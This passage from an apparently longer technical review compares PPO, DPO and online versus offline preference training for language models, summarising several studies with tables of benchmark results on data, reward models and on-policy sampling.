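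The two methods are therefore unstable in different ways. PPO can fail even on suitable data if the batch is too small or the advantages are badly scaled, but better settings can fix this. DPO has fewer settings to get wrong, but it can fail when the answers in its pairs are unlike the model's own. PPO was also less repeatable than DPO in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), which compared the parameter changes from training Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds. The average cosine similarity between these changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, was at least 0.998 for DPO and between 0.87 and 0.93 for PPO. This doesn't show that DPO trained the model well, since it could make the same mistake every time.

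Tuning may also partly explain DPO's failures on code. Xu and colleagues varied its batch size and, in a separate test, β, but they report only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, which is twice the rate used in some successful DPO projects. They did not add an imitation term, which Razin and colleagues found could limit how much probability preferred answers lose. On the code tasks, they trained DPO for one pass because its performance was deteriorating, whereas they trained PPO for 16 passes and kept the version that did best on validation problems.

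### What the comparison leaves mixed together

PPO's lead over ordinary DPO could come from its optimiser, its reward model or its newly sampled answers. Iterative DPO also uses a reward model and newly sampled answers, so its results on the dialogue datasets help narrow down the cause. It recovered more than half of PPO's extra reward on the Helpful and Harmless data. On SafeRLHF, it recovered all of PPO's safety advantage but none of its helpfulness advantage.

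The remaining gap doesn't isolate the policy gradient's value, because the two methods also differed in their training data. Repeated DPO collected new answers once per round, while PPO collected them for every batch. Turning scores into pairs also discards information about how much better one answer is than another. On APPS, the pairs for the hardest problems often included a solution from the dataset, so the model still hadn't generated part of the training data itself.

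The programming tasks involved no human preferences, so their results show that a policy gradient can make good use of a checkable reward, not that it makes good use of people's comparisons. PPO's clearest successes over SFT on hard problems and DPO's complete collapse both come from these tasks. The evidence for PPO on preference data comes from the two dialogue datasets, and it is strong on SafeRLHF and more modest on Helpful and Harmless.

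The preference data also had a large effect. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one helpfulness subset of the Helpful and Harmless data, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, slightly below DPO's score on the full set.

### Later comparisons

*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a set of openly documented language models, compared PPO and DPO without much tuning of PPO. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The team acknowledged that more tuning might have put PPO ahead, but chose DPO for most of its preference training because it needed less compute.

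PPO also showed no advantage in a much larger sweep. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and the Helpful and Harmless data. DPO, IPO, best-of-n imitation and simpler policy-gradient methods were among the best, but PPO was not. However, their DPO collected new preferences during training, so the result does not show that fixed pairs are enough. They varied PPO's learning rate, KL weight and one other setting, but not its batch size. They estimated that their judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was only about 70% accurate.

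Ma and colleagues repeated DPO training on SafeRLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and got a safety rate of 68.2%, close to Xu and colleagues' 71.8% on unfiltered data. A modified loss that gives more weight to the preferred answer raised Ma and colleagues' rate to 86.2%, so some of DPO's weakness on this dataset seems fixable without new samples or a separate reward model. They did not run PPO for comparison.

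The most recent controlled study, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), used shared code for every method but left PPO out of the main comparison. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained with a variant of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT and 49.1% with DPO. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that online reinforcement learning can beat DPO when answers are checkable. The advantage disappeared on MATH, a harder set of problems on which all five methods tested scored within 0.54 percentage points of one another. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO beat SFT on GSM8K by 83.9% to 76.4%, but Li did not run the online methods at that size.

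Online training was also sensitive to the exact form of the update. The smaller model solved 31.2% of GSM8K before any of this training. After one pass through the training data with two other GRPO variants, it solved 39.6% with one and 5.2% with the other.

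## How much the data matters and how much the algorithm

Xu and colleagues held the preference data fixed and changed the training method. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the training method, the preference data, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training, one at a time. They started from the SFT version of Tulu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their 11 benchmarks cover six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores.

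### Fourteen preference datasets under DPO

The researchers first trained the same model with DPO on 14 sets of preference pairs. The labels came from people, votes on web forums, and other language models. UltraFeedback counts as two of the 14 sets because the researchers ranked its answers in two ways, by GPT-4's overall score and by the average of GPT-4's scores for separate qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

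| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | Models | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Models | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Models | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Models | 12,859 | 57.2 |
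| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Models | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

With the same algorithm and starting model, preference training could add 4.2 points or take away 5.3, depending on the dataset, a range of 9.5 points. Five of the datasets left the model within half a point of its starting score.

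Much of the spread comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Training on its 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. The visitors may also have been voting against refusals. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the spread is 4.8 points.

The gains were largest in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best model trained on UltraFeedback scored 12.7 and 8.6 points higher than the SFT model. Factual knowledge scores changed by less than a point with every dataset. Preference pairs like these seem to affect how a model answers much more than its factual knowledge.

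### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

Ivison and colleagues compared the algorithms on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used, and took PPO's prompts from those pairs too.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
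| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, by an average of 0.7 points, which was statistically significant. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It led by 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one part of the instruction-following score.

Some of these averages depend on a single dataset. PPO's safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was behind by an average of 0.2 points. Most of the reasoning lead comes from Nectar. The coding lead is the most dependable, since PPO was ahead on all five datasets. The researchers also noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being shown how, which may explain some of the reasoning gain.

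The overall lead is also small relative to the noise. The same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in this comparison and 61.7 in a separate test of batch sizes. A check with Llama 3 8B supports a small PPO advantage, with scores of 64.9 for PPO and 64.1 for DPO. (Ivison and colleagues write at one point that DPO did better here, but their published scores show the opposite.)

More preference pairs could make up for using DPO, the weaker algorithm. DPO scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on the full versions of StackExchange, Helpful and Harmless, and Nectar, which have 2.6 to 8.2 times as many pairs, than PPO did on the reduced versions. PPO might have gained from the extra pairs too, but the researchers did not run it on the full datasets. On UltraFeedback, PPO already took three days after about ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours.

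### Larger reward models and better-matched prompts

Ivison and colleagues tried to improve PPO by using a better reward model. They increased the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, and separately trained it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 preference pairs.

Reward models that did better in a best-of-16 test with the SFT model did not reliably produce better policies. The larger reward model increased the gain over a single answer from 5.8 to 10.3 points on the benchmarks suited to this test, but after PPO training it raised the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The mixture also improved the 13-billion-parameter reward model's results in the best-of-16 test, but it lowered the score after PPO from 62.2 to 61.6.

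Unlabelled prompts helped PPO most when they closely matched the test. PPO reached 62% accuracy on the GSM8K test when it used prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The SFT model scored 46%, and the best model trained on the full set of UltraFeedback prompts scored 58%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts from outside UltraFeedback, probably because its scores were less reliable there. Mixing in extra mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall score for general ability with all four reward models.

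### Why the ranking depends on what was tried

The effects on the overall score compare as follows.

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 datasets, under DPO | +9.5 |
| The same without Chatbot Arena | +4.8 |
| UltraFeedback ranked by separate scores instead of one overall score | +0.7 |
| DPO to PPO, average over five datasets | +0.7 |
| DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback | +1.2 |
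| 13- to 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on UltraFeedback | +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback to mixed data for the reward model | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback to mixed prompts for PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matters most, then the algorithm, then the reward model, then the prompts. Their results fit this order, but the effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the first row is the difference between the best and worst of 14 options and the fourth is the average difference between two. Adding options can widen a range but can't narrow it. For example, including a dataset with every label reversed would have widened the range further without adding evidence about the value of good data.

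A more even comparison uses the average change in score when a developer swaps one option for another. Under DPO, swapping any one of the five datasets in the matched comparison for another changes the score by an average of 2.9 points. Swapping DPO for PPO changes it by 0.7. On this measure, data still matters about four times as much as the algorithm.

The range of algorithms was also narrow, since both were established methods that the researchers had tuned in pilot runs. Including badly configured algorithms would have made the choice of algorithm look far more important. Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO, for example, scored below the SFT model on programming problems. The prompts could also matter more than the algorithm. When the researchers used the mixed prompts with Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the overall score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, a larger change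 than any they found between DPO and PPO.

Ranking UltraFeedback's answers by separate scores improved results as much as switching from DPO to PPO does on average, and it required no new answers. The comparison used one run of each version, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it shows that a modest change in the labels can match a change of algorithm.

### Better preferred answers or a clearer contrast

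A preference pair could be useful because the preferred answer is good and the model learns to produce it, or because the difference between the two answers indicates how the model should improve.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than the gap in quality within the pair. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with DPO and scored every answer with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They chose different answers to the same UltraFeedback prompts so that they could vary the preferred answer's quality and the gap separately. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the SFT model scored 12.7% before DPO.

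| Quality of preferred answers | Gap within the pair | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Improving the preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between preferred and rejected answers stayed roughly constant, while widening that gap without changing the preferred answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

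Pan and colleagues also identify a case in which DPO almost becomes imitation. Suppose the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected answer is always a fresh sample from the current policy. The weight in the DPO gradient stays close to one half if β is small. Each rejected answer then pushes the policy away from itself, but the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is exactly zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. These pushes cancel, and the remaining update is close to that of

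(β/2) · [SFT loss on the preferred answers + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

In their experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same preferred answers. The two scored within a point of each other on the other benchmarks. Ordinary DPO, trained to prefer the best available answer to the worst, had a similar win rate of 36.5% but scored 3 to 5 points higher than SFT on general knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness. So the rejected answers still helped in these areas, though they made little difference to the win rate.

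Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from the same starting model. They had the 3B and 1.5B versions of Qwen 2.5 answer about 271,000 prompts and always labelled the 3B model's answer as preferred. On 11 benchmarks, the starting model averaged 57.2, about the same as the 3B model (57.5) and well above the 1.5B model (45.8). DPO on these pairs raised the starting model's average to 63.4. Using Tulu 3's own preference data instead, which includes answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

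Imitation cannot explain a gain of that size, because the answers were no better than the model's own. In an earlier test, the team kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

In an artificial experiment that isolates the effect, Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer was preferred to a two-heading one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the number to 4.4. With DPO, the model learned that more headings were better and went far beyond any example, which shows that moving in the preferred direction isn't always an improvement.

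A formula that Pan and colleagues derive helps to explain how this can happen. Let π_w be the distribution of preferred answers and π_l that of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

Suppose the panicking user gets an empathetic reply in 50% of the reference model's answers, 50% of the rejected answers and 60% of the preferred answers. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes an empathetic reply 60% of the time, matching the preferred answers. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, which amplifies the small difference between the preferred and rejected answers so much that the policy writes an empathetic reply about 98% of the time.

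Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity α with the correct direction. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it along the difference between the two teachers. The useful part of that movement is proportional to

(α_strong − α_weak) · (1 − α_student²),

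which is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors can cancel the benefit if they reinforce the student's own, but in high dimensions random errors rarely line up that way.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that a wider quality gap between the paired answers helped only up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Improving the preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the student's, and added little after that. Both studies therefore found small returns from widening a gap that was already adequate. Pan and colleagues' weakest preferred answers came from an older dataset that includes answers from models much worse than Tulu 3, so they may have been below the level where further improvement adds little. The studies also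 used different measures, since one relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and the other on an average of 11 benchmarks.

Results from Ivison and colleagues fit the second account somewhat better. They trained on three subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts each. One subset used answers only from strong models, one only from middling models and one only from weak models. The overall scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. But the weak models' answers varied more in quality, so wider gaps between preferred and rejected answers may have compensated for worse preferred answers.

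A gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers also does not always help. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the student worse. During training, the student became less likely to produce either answer, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because both were much better than anything the student would write.

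If some preference pairs are better than others, a developer who chooses them carefully might need fewer labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. This did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was stability with Gemma 2B, where the selected pairs avoided a collapse in general ability that random selection sometimes caused.

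The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of pairs. When a small, weak reward model supplied the labels, win rates under that model often exceeded 90%, while average accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Oh and colleagues tested only one method of selecting pairs, so a better one may exist, but their results suggest that the source of the labels deserves more attention in online DPO.

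### Whether the labels need to come from people

In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the best dataset was labelled by GPT-4 and the worst consists entirely of human votes. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, so this result does not show that GPT-4 gives better labels than people. AlpacaFarm offers a closer comparison, although it has twice as many GPT-4 labels as human ones. Training on its GPT-4 labels led to a score of 56.9, compared with 56.2 for its human labels. The form of the labels also matters. HelpSteer, in which people score several qualities separately, did about as well as Helpful and Harmless with a seventeenth of the pairs.

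Model-made labels also have an advantage in the evaluation. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and is also the judge for AlpacaEval, so a model trained on GPT-4's ratings will do well there for that reason alone. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, AlpacaEval 2 win rates kept rising while GSM8K accuracy fell. The shared judge cannot fully explain UltraFeedback's strong results, because UltraFeedback also produced the highest reasoning score of the 14 datasets, and the reasoning benchmarks are scored against known answers.

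Geng and colleagues went further and always counted the larger model's answer as preferred, so no human or model had to compare the answers in a pair. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's choices 80.5% of the time. Training with it gave an average of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels. In this experiment, DPO needed a signal that favoured better answers more often than not, and the difference in model size was enough to provide one. Human judgements may still have entered indirectly, through the training of the Qwen models.

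In these results, preference pairs have a large effect on the trained model, but on current benchmarks the preferences don't have to come from people. None of the four studies had people judge the trained models, so the evidence for replacing human labels comes almost entirely from automatic tests.

Cost explains much of the shift from human to model-generated preference labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about $1 or more and a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but relatively unbiased, and model labels as consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not a bias they all share, and the trained model can learn that bias.

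Lambert adds that companies still regard human data as a significant competitive advantage, although academic results often show that model labels work as well as human ones. Some research supports having people label the difficult comparisons and a model label the rest. He knows of no study that has measured the best balance of human and model labels across a broad range of tasks.

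## The same loss on fixed answers and on freshly sampled ones

Ivison and colleagues changed the pairs and the labels, but their DPO runs all learned from a fixed set of answers. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt at each step, a judge picks the better one, and the policy is updated on that pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Winata and colleagues write this loss with both answers drawn from the policy being trained instead of from a dataset.

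Changing a policy's parameters also changes which answers it will sample. A policy gradient includes this effect. Online DPO leaves it out and computes the gradient as if each new pair had come from a fixed dataset, so it is still not a policy-gradient method. If online DPO beats offline DPO, the advantage must therefore come from the new answers or their labels.

### Online training with a stronger judge

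Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The offline version used the datasets' human labels. In the online version, the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between each pair of new answers.

Human raters preferred online DPO's summaries in 63.7% of comparisons and offline DPO's in 7.7%, with the rest tied. The split was 58.6% to 20.2% for helpfulness and 60.3% to 3.8% for harmlessness. Online versions of IPO and SLiC also beat their offline versions on summaries. Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 training steps, but the researchers compared the best version of each model, so training for too long does not explain its poor results.

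The judge, PaLM 2-L, might explain these results, because it added its own preferences throughout online training, while the offline model had only the original human labels. The judge's instructions also had a large effect. When Guo and colleagues told it to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above that of the SFT model. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a lot when a larger one judges its new answers, but not how much of the improvement comes from the new answers and how much from a better judge.

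The format of a judge's feedback may matter too. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges agreed with people more often when scoring answers than when choosing between two. Their method trains the policy to imitate its own answers, using these scores to weight them, and it outperformed Guo and colleagues' method in automatic evaluations.

### The same preference data for both methods

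In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) designed a test in which the online method had no better judge than the offline one. They used four datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. As in Gao and colleagues' simulation, a gold model replaced human judgement. The team trained this 11-billion-parameter model on the original labels, then used it to relabel all the training pairs.

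The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used those pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which takes two answers together and predicts which is better. The proxy then labelled the new answers that the policy wrote during training. The gold model labelled none of these new answers, so both methods got all their information about its preferences from the same pairs.

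Both methods used the IPO loss, which moves the gap between two answers' log ratios towards a fixed target. PPO would have been harder to test this way because it requires on-policy samples and has no natural offline version. IPO also avoided the complications of training a value model.

The set-up somewhat favoured offline training in two ways. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting model on both the preferred and the rejected answers from the four datasets, so the fixed pairs resembled the model's own answers. They also tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline method, but only one configuration for the online method. However, earlier work had tuned much of that configuration on the summarisation task.

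The researchers used the gold model to compare each policy's answers on 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent, which they had trained online against the gold model. They then plotted the policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. Under both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness.

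Gao and colleagues had warned that KL divergence can be a misleading way to compare different optimisers. That concern is smaller here because both methods used the same loss, and the peak win rates do not depend on KL divergence. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not give the offline method extra computation to match the online method, which had to train a proxy and generate new answers throughout.

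Online learning has an obvious advantage in games or robotics, where an agent that tries something new finds out how well it really worked. Tang's online policy got feedback only from a proxy that had learned from old answers and made mistakes. Sampling new answers still helped, so the researchers tested five possible explanations.

### Training on the same answers in a different order

The online policy changes as it trains, so it may produce a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this wider coverage explains the gap, the researchers saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 per step for 4,000 steps), including the proxy's labels. They then trained a new policy offline on the saved pairs in random order.

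Offline training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the same starting model saw the same data in the same sequence. Shuffling leaves the prompts, answers and labels unchanged, so if the content of the data were responsible for the online policy's success, the shuffled version should have done about as well.

On most of the datasets, offline training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, but on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. Coverage may therefore be enough to explain the gap between online and offline training on some datasets, but it does not explain the gap in general.

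The panicking user's request shows how the order of comparisons could matter. Suppose the SFT model usually writes brisk advice like answer A and sometimes acknowledges the stress, as answer B does. Early in an online run, most of the informative pairs compare A with B, and training on them makes B more common. Later the policy writes mainly answers like B, so new pairs compare an adequate version of B with a better one. If the pairs come in random order, the policy may train on two versions of B while it still writes mostly A. It may also train on A against B after it has stopped writing A, when making A even less likely barely changes its answers.

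The shuffling test also helps answer the question that Guo and colleagues' experiment left open. The proxy labeled both the shuffled pairs and the online pairs, so having a separate model label many new answers was not enough to close the gap. How closely those answers matched the policy at the time of training seems to have mattered too.

That match did not have to be exact. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, performance stayed about the same, and it fell substantially only after more extensive shuffling. So a developer can probably generate answers in batches and train on them while they are slightly out of date. PPO already does this when it takes several gradient steps on one batch, and repeated rounds of DPO let the answers get more out of date.

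The original order matches each pair to the current policy, but it also runs from weaker answers to better ones. Shuffling breaks both patterns, so it is uncertain which one explains its effect. Random order can leave the policy training on poor early answers near the end, so the researchers also tested a dataset without such answers.

### High-quality answers written by another policy

For this test, the team sampled two answers per prompt from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The resulting offline training data had better answers than the original dataset and more accurate labels than the proxy could provide.

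The policy improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that had generated its training data. In theory, IPO's optimal policy should improve on the one that generated the data, but the theory assumes that the data covers every possible answer. The differences between two excellent answers can be of little use for improving the much weaker answers that the SFT model writes. Geng and colleagues later saw a related failure, when DPO on pairs of answers from much larger models made their student model worse.

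The researchers also varied where each side of a pair came from:

| Answers in each pair | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original pairs, which resemble the SFT model's answers | Among the best |
| SFT model and online policy after 800 steps | About as good, with the order varying by dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Both from the online policy after 4,000 steps | Worse |

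Training worked better when at least one answer was close to what the starting model would write. A larger difference between the answers did not help if both came from policies that had moved away from that model. This evidence suggests that a developer who can collect preferences only once should collect them on the SFT model's own answers.

### Good classifiers and good writers

Offline training may also do worse because the policy has to learn the preferences by itself. The proxy was generally a more accurate classifier than the policies. It ranked about 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. It also ranked the new online answers more accurately than either kind of policy, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

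However, policies that were better at classifying answers did not write better ones. The researchers used each policy's implicit rewards to rank the original pairs. Offline policies ranked the gold model's preferred answer higher 60–70% of the time. Online policies did so less than 50% of the time, yet their answers won more often. Even among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

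Offline and online training reward different things even when they share a loss. Offline training reuses the same pairs, so a policy can lower its loss by ranking them better, even if it would never write anything similar. In online training, the policy's answers change as it learns, so it never has a fixed set to master. It keeps moving probability towards answers that the proxy prefers. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when they compared RRHF with PPO.

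None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank pairs of its own answers significantly better than chance. An ideal policy would rank them correctly if the gold preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so all of the policies were probably far from the best solution that the theory describes.

The probability of the original preferred answers fell under both methods, but it fell more under offline training. So much of the offline policies' classification skill came from lowering the probability of rejected answers even further. Razin and colleagues studied this fall in the probability of preferred answers, which is called likelihood displacement. New samples give the online policy a chance to correct it.

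### A simpler loss and larger models

IPO trains the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, and this contrast might cause the trouble with fixed data. To test this, the researchers replaced IPO with imitation of the better answer, which is best-of-2 used for training. Online imitation still beat offline imitation on two datasets. On Chatbot Arena the two differed little, with offline slightly ahead after longer training.

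Under this loss, by contrast, offline imitation of the shuffled online answers closely matched online imitation, so the coverage explanation works here. That limits the case for strict on-policy sampling. Imitation needs the good answers that an online run would produce, but their order seems to matter little, whereas it matters much more with a contrastive loss such as IPO or DPO. One plausible reason is that imitation always raises the probability of a good answer, while a contrastive loss can lower the probability of both answers without controlling which other answers become more likely. In practice, using the shuffled dataset saves no work with either loss, because creating it requires a complete online run.

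The team tested model size as the last explanation by training policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy as before. On two of three datasets, larger policies did almost as well on the shuffled data as they did with online training, so the order of the data mattered less for them. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also narrowed with size, but much more slowly.

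The largest of these policies is small compared with current frontier models, and the researchers had to shorten its training to save compute, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap would keep narrowing or level off. The experiments also used no human judges. The gold model belonged to the same T5 family as the proxy, so it may share some of the proxy's errors and overrate an online policy that exploits them.

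Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning is fundamentally necessary for alignment, but their own tests don't support a claim that strong, given the results for Chatbot Arena and for imitation. They also accept that offline methods don't have to perform badly. An offline algorithm effectively becomes an online one if a developer keeps replacing the dataset with new answers from the latest policy.

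### When new answers help most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) offer a reason the benefit varies between datasets. They argue that on-policy sampling matters most when the reference model rarely writes the best answers. If the model already writes them often, offline training can find them.

They tested this with invented preferences about length, so they could measure true quality exactly. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the best answers were very unlike the reference model's usual output. In another, the best answers were those closest to the average length of 203. The researchers trained with PPO and used 64 answers per gradient step throughout, but changed how many the policy generated at a time. When it generated 64, every answer was fresh, but when it generated 256, the later steps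 used answers from an older version of the policy.

Fresher answers led to better results when short answers were best, but made almost no difference when answers of average length were best. The advantage was even clearer in a third task, where short answers were best but 95% of the answers in the preference data came from a distribution unlike the reference model's. Two other online algorithms also did better with fresher samples on AlpacaFarm, a more realistic preference dataset. Chatbot Arena may have been an exception in Tang and colleagues' tests because good answers to its prompts were already common, but neither team checked this.

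Reusing recent answers did less harm than using old ones. PPO performed about as well with eight gradient steps on each answer as with one, probably because clipping limits the effect of answers that have become unlikely. When the model was repeatedly trained to imitate the best sample, two steps per answer worked better than one, but many more slowed progress. These results agree with the finding that slight shuffling is harmless.

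Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad answers, as DPO and policy gradients do, has a benefit separate from that of online sampling. Methods that did either generally beat offline imitation, and doing both could help more than doing one. By this account, offline DPO shares PPO's advantage of lowering the probability of bad answers but lacks the advantage of online sampling.

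### A protein model and a research agent

A recent result from biology shows a large gap between online and offline DPO. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) trained Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. They scored its predictions for the protein calmodulin by TM-score, which measures similarity to the known structure. The maximum score is 1, and a score above 0.5 indicates the same overall fold.

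Both versions of DPO had the same limit on the number of scores. Offline DPO used them all on structures from the original model, formed pairs once and trained until it stopped improving. Online DPO divided them over several rounds, each with new structures from the updated model. With 100 scores, the two performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean TM-score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every limit tested. That was below the roughly 0.60 achieved by keeping the best tenth of the original model's predictions.

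More training is unlikely to have helped offline DPO much, since at the largest budget it already ran for about 22 hours, compared with an hour and a half for online DPO. But online DPO's advantage has a different source here than in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Every new structure received a true score, so online DPO got accurate information about increasingly good structures, while offline DPO used its whole budget on the original model's weaker ones. In RLHF, the equivalent would be to keep asking people about the policy's latest answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. Adding samples scored only by a fixed reward model would provide less information.

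The online version also reset its reference model to the current policy at each round, which weakened the pull towards the original model and may have produced some of the gain. Kalisz and colleagues compared the two versions on only one protein, with three to five runs each. The gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the result may not carry over to chatbots, because the experiment used a diffusion model scored against a known structure.

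Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite conclusion in *OffSeeker*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. The model first learned to imitate 33,000 successful searches by stronger models. After this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. The researchers then paired the best two with the worst two to form about 21,000 preference pairs for offline DPO.

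The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on six tests, with WebExplorer, a similar-sized agent trained with online reinforcement learning, for comparison.

| Test | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
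| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

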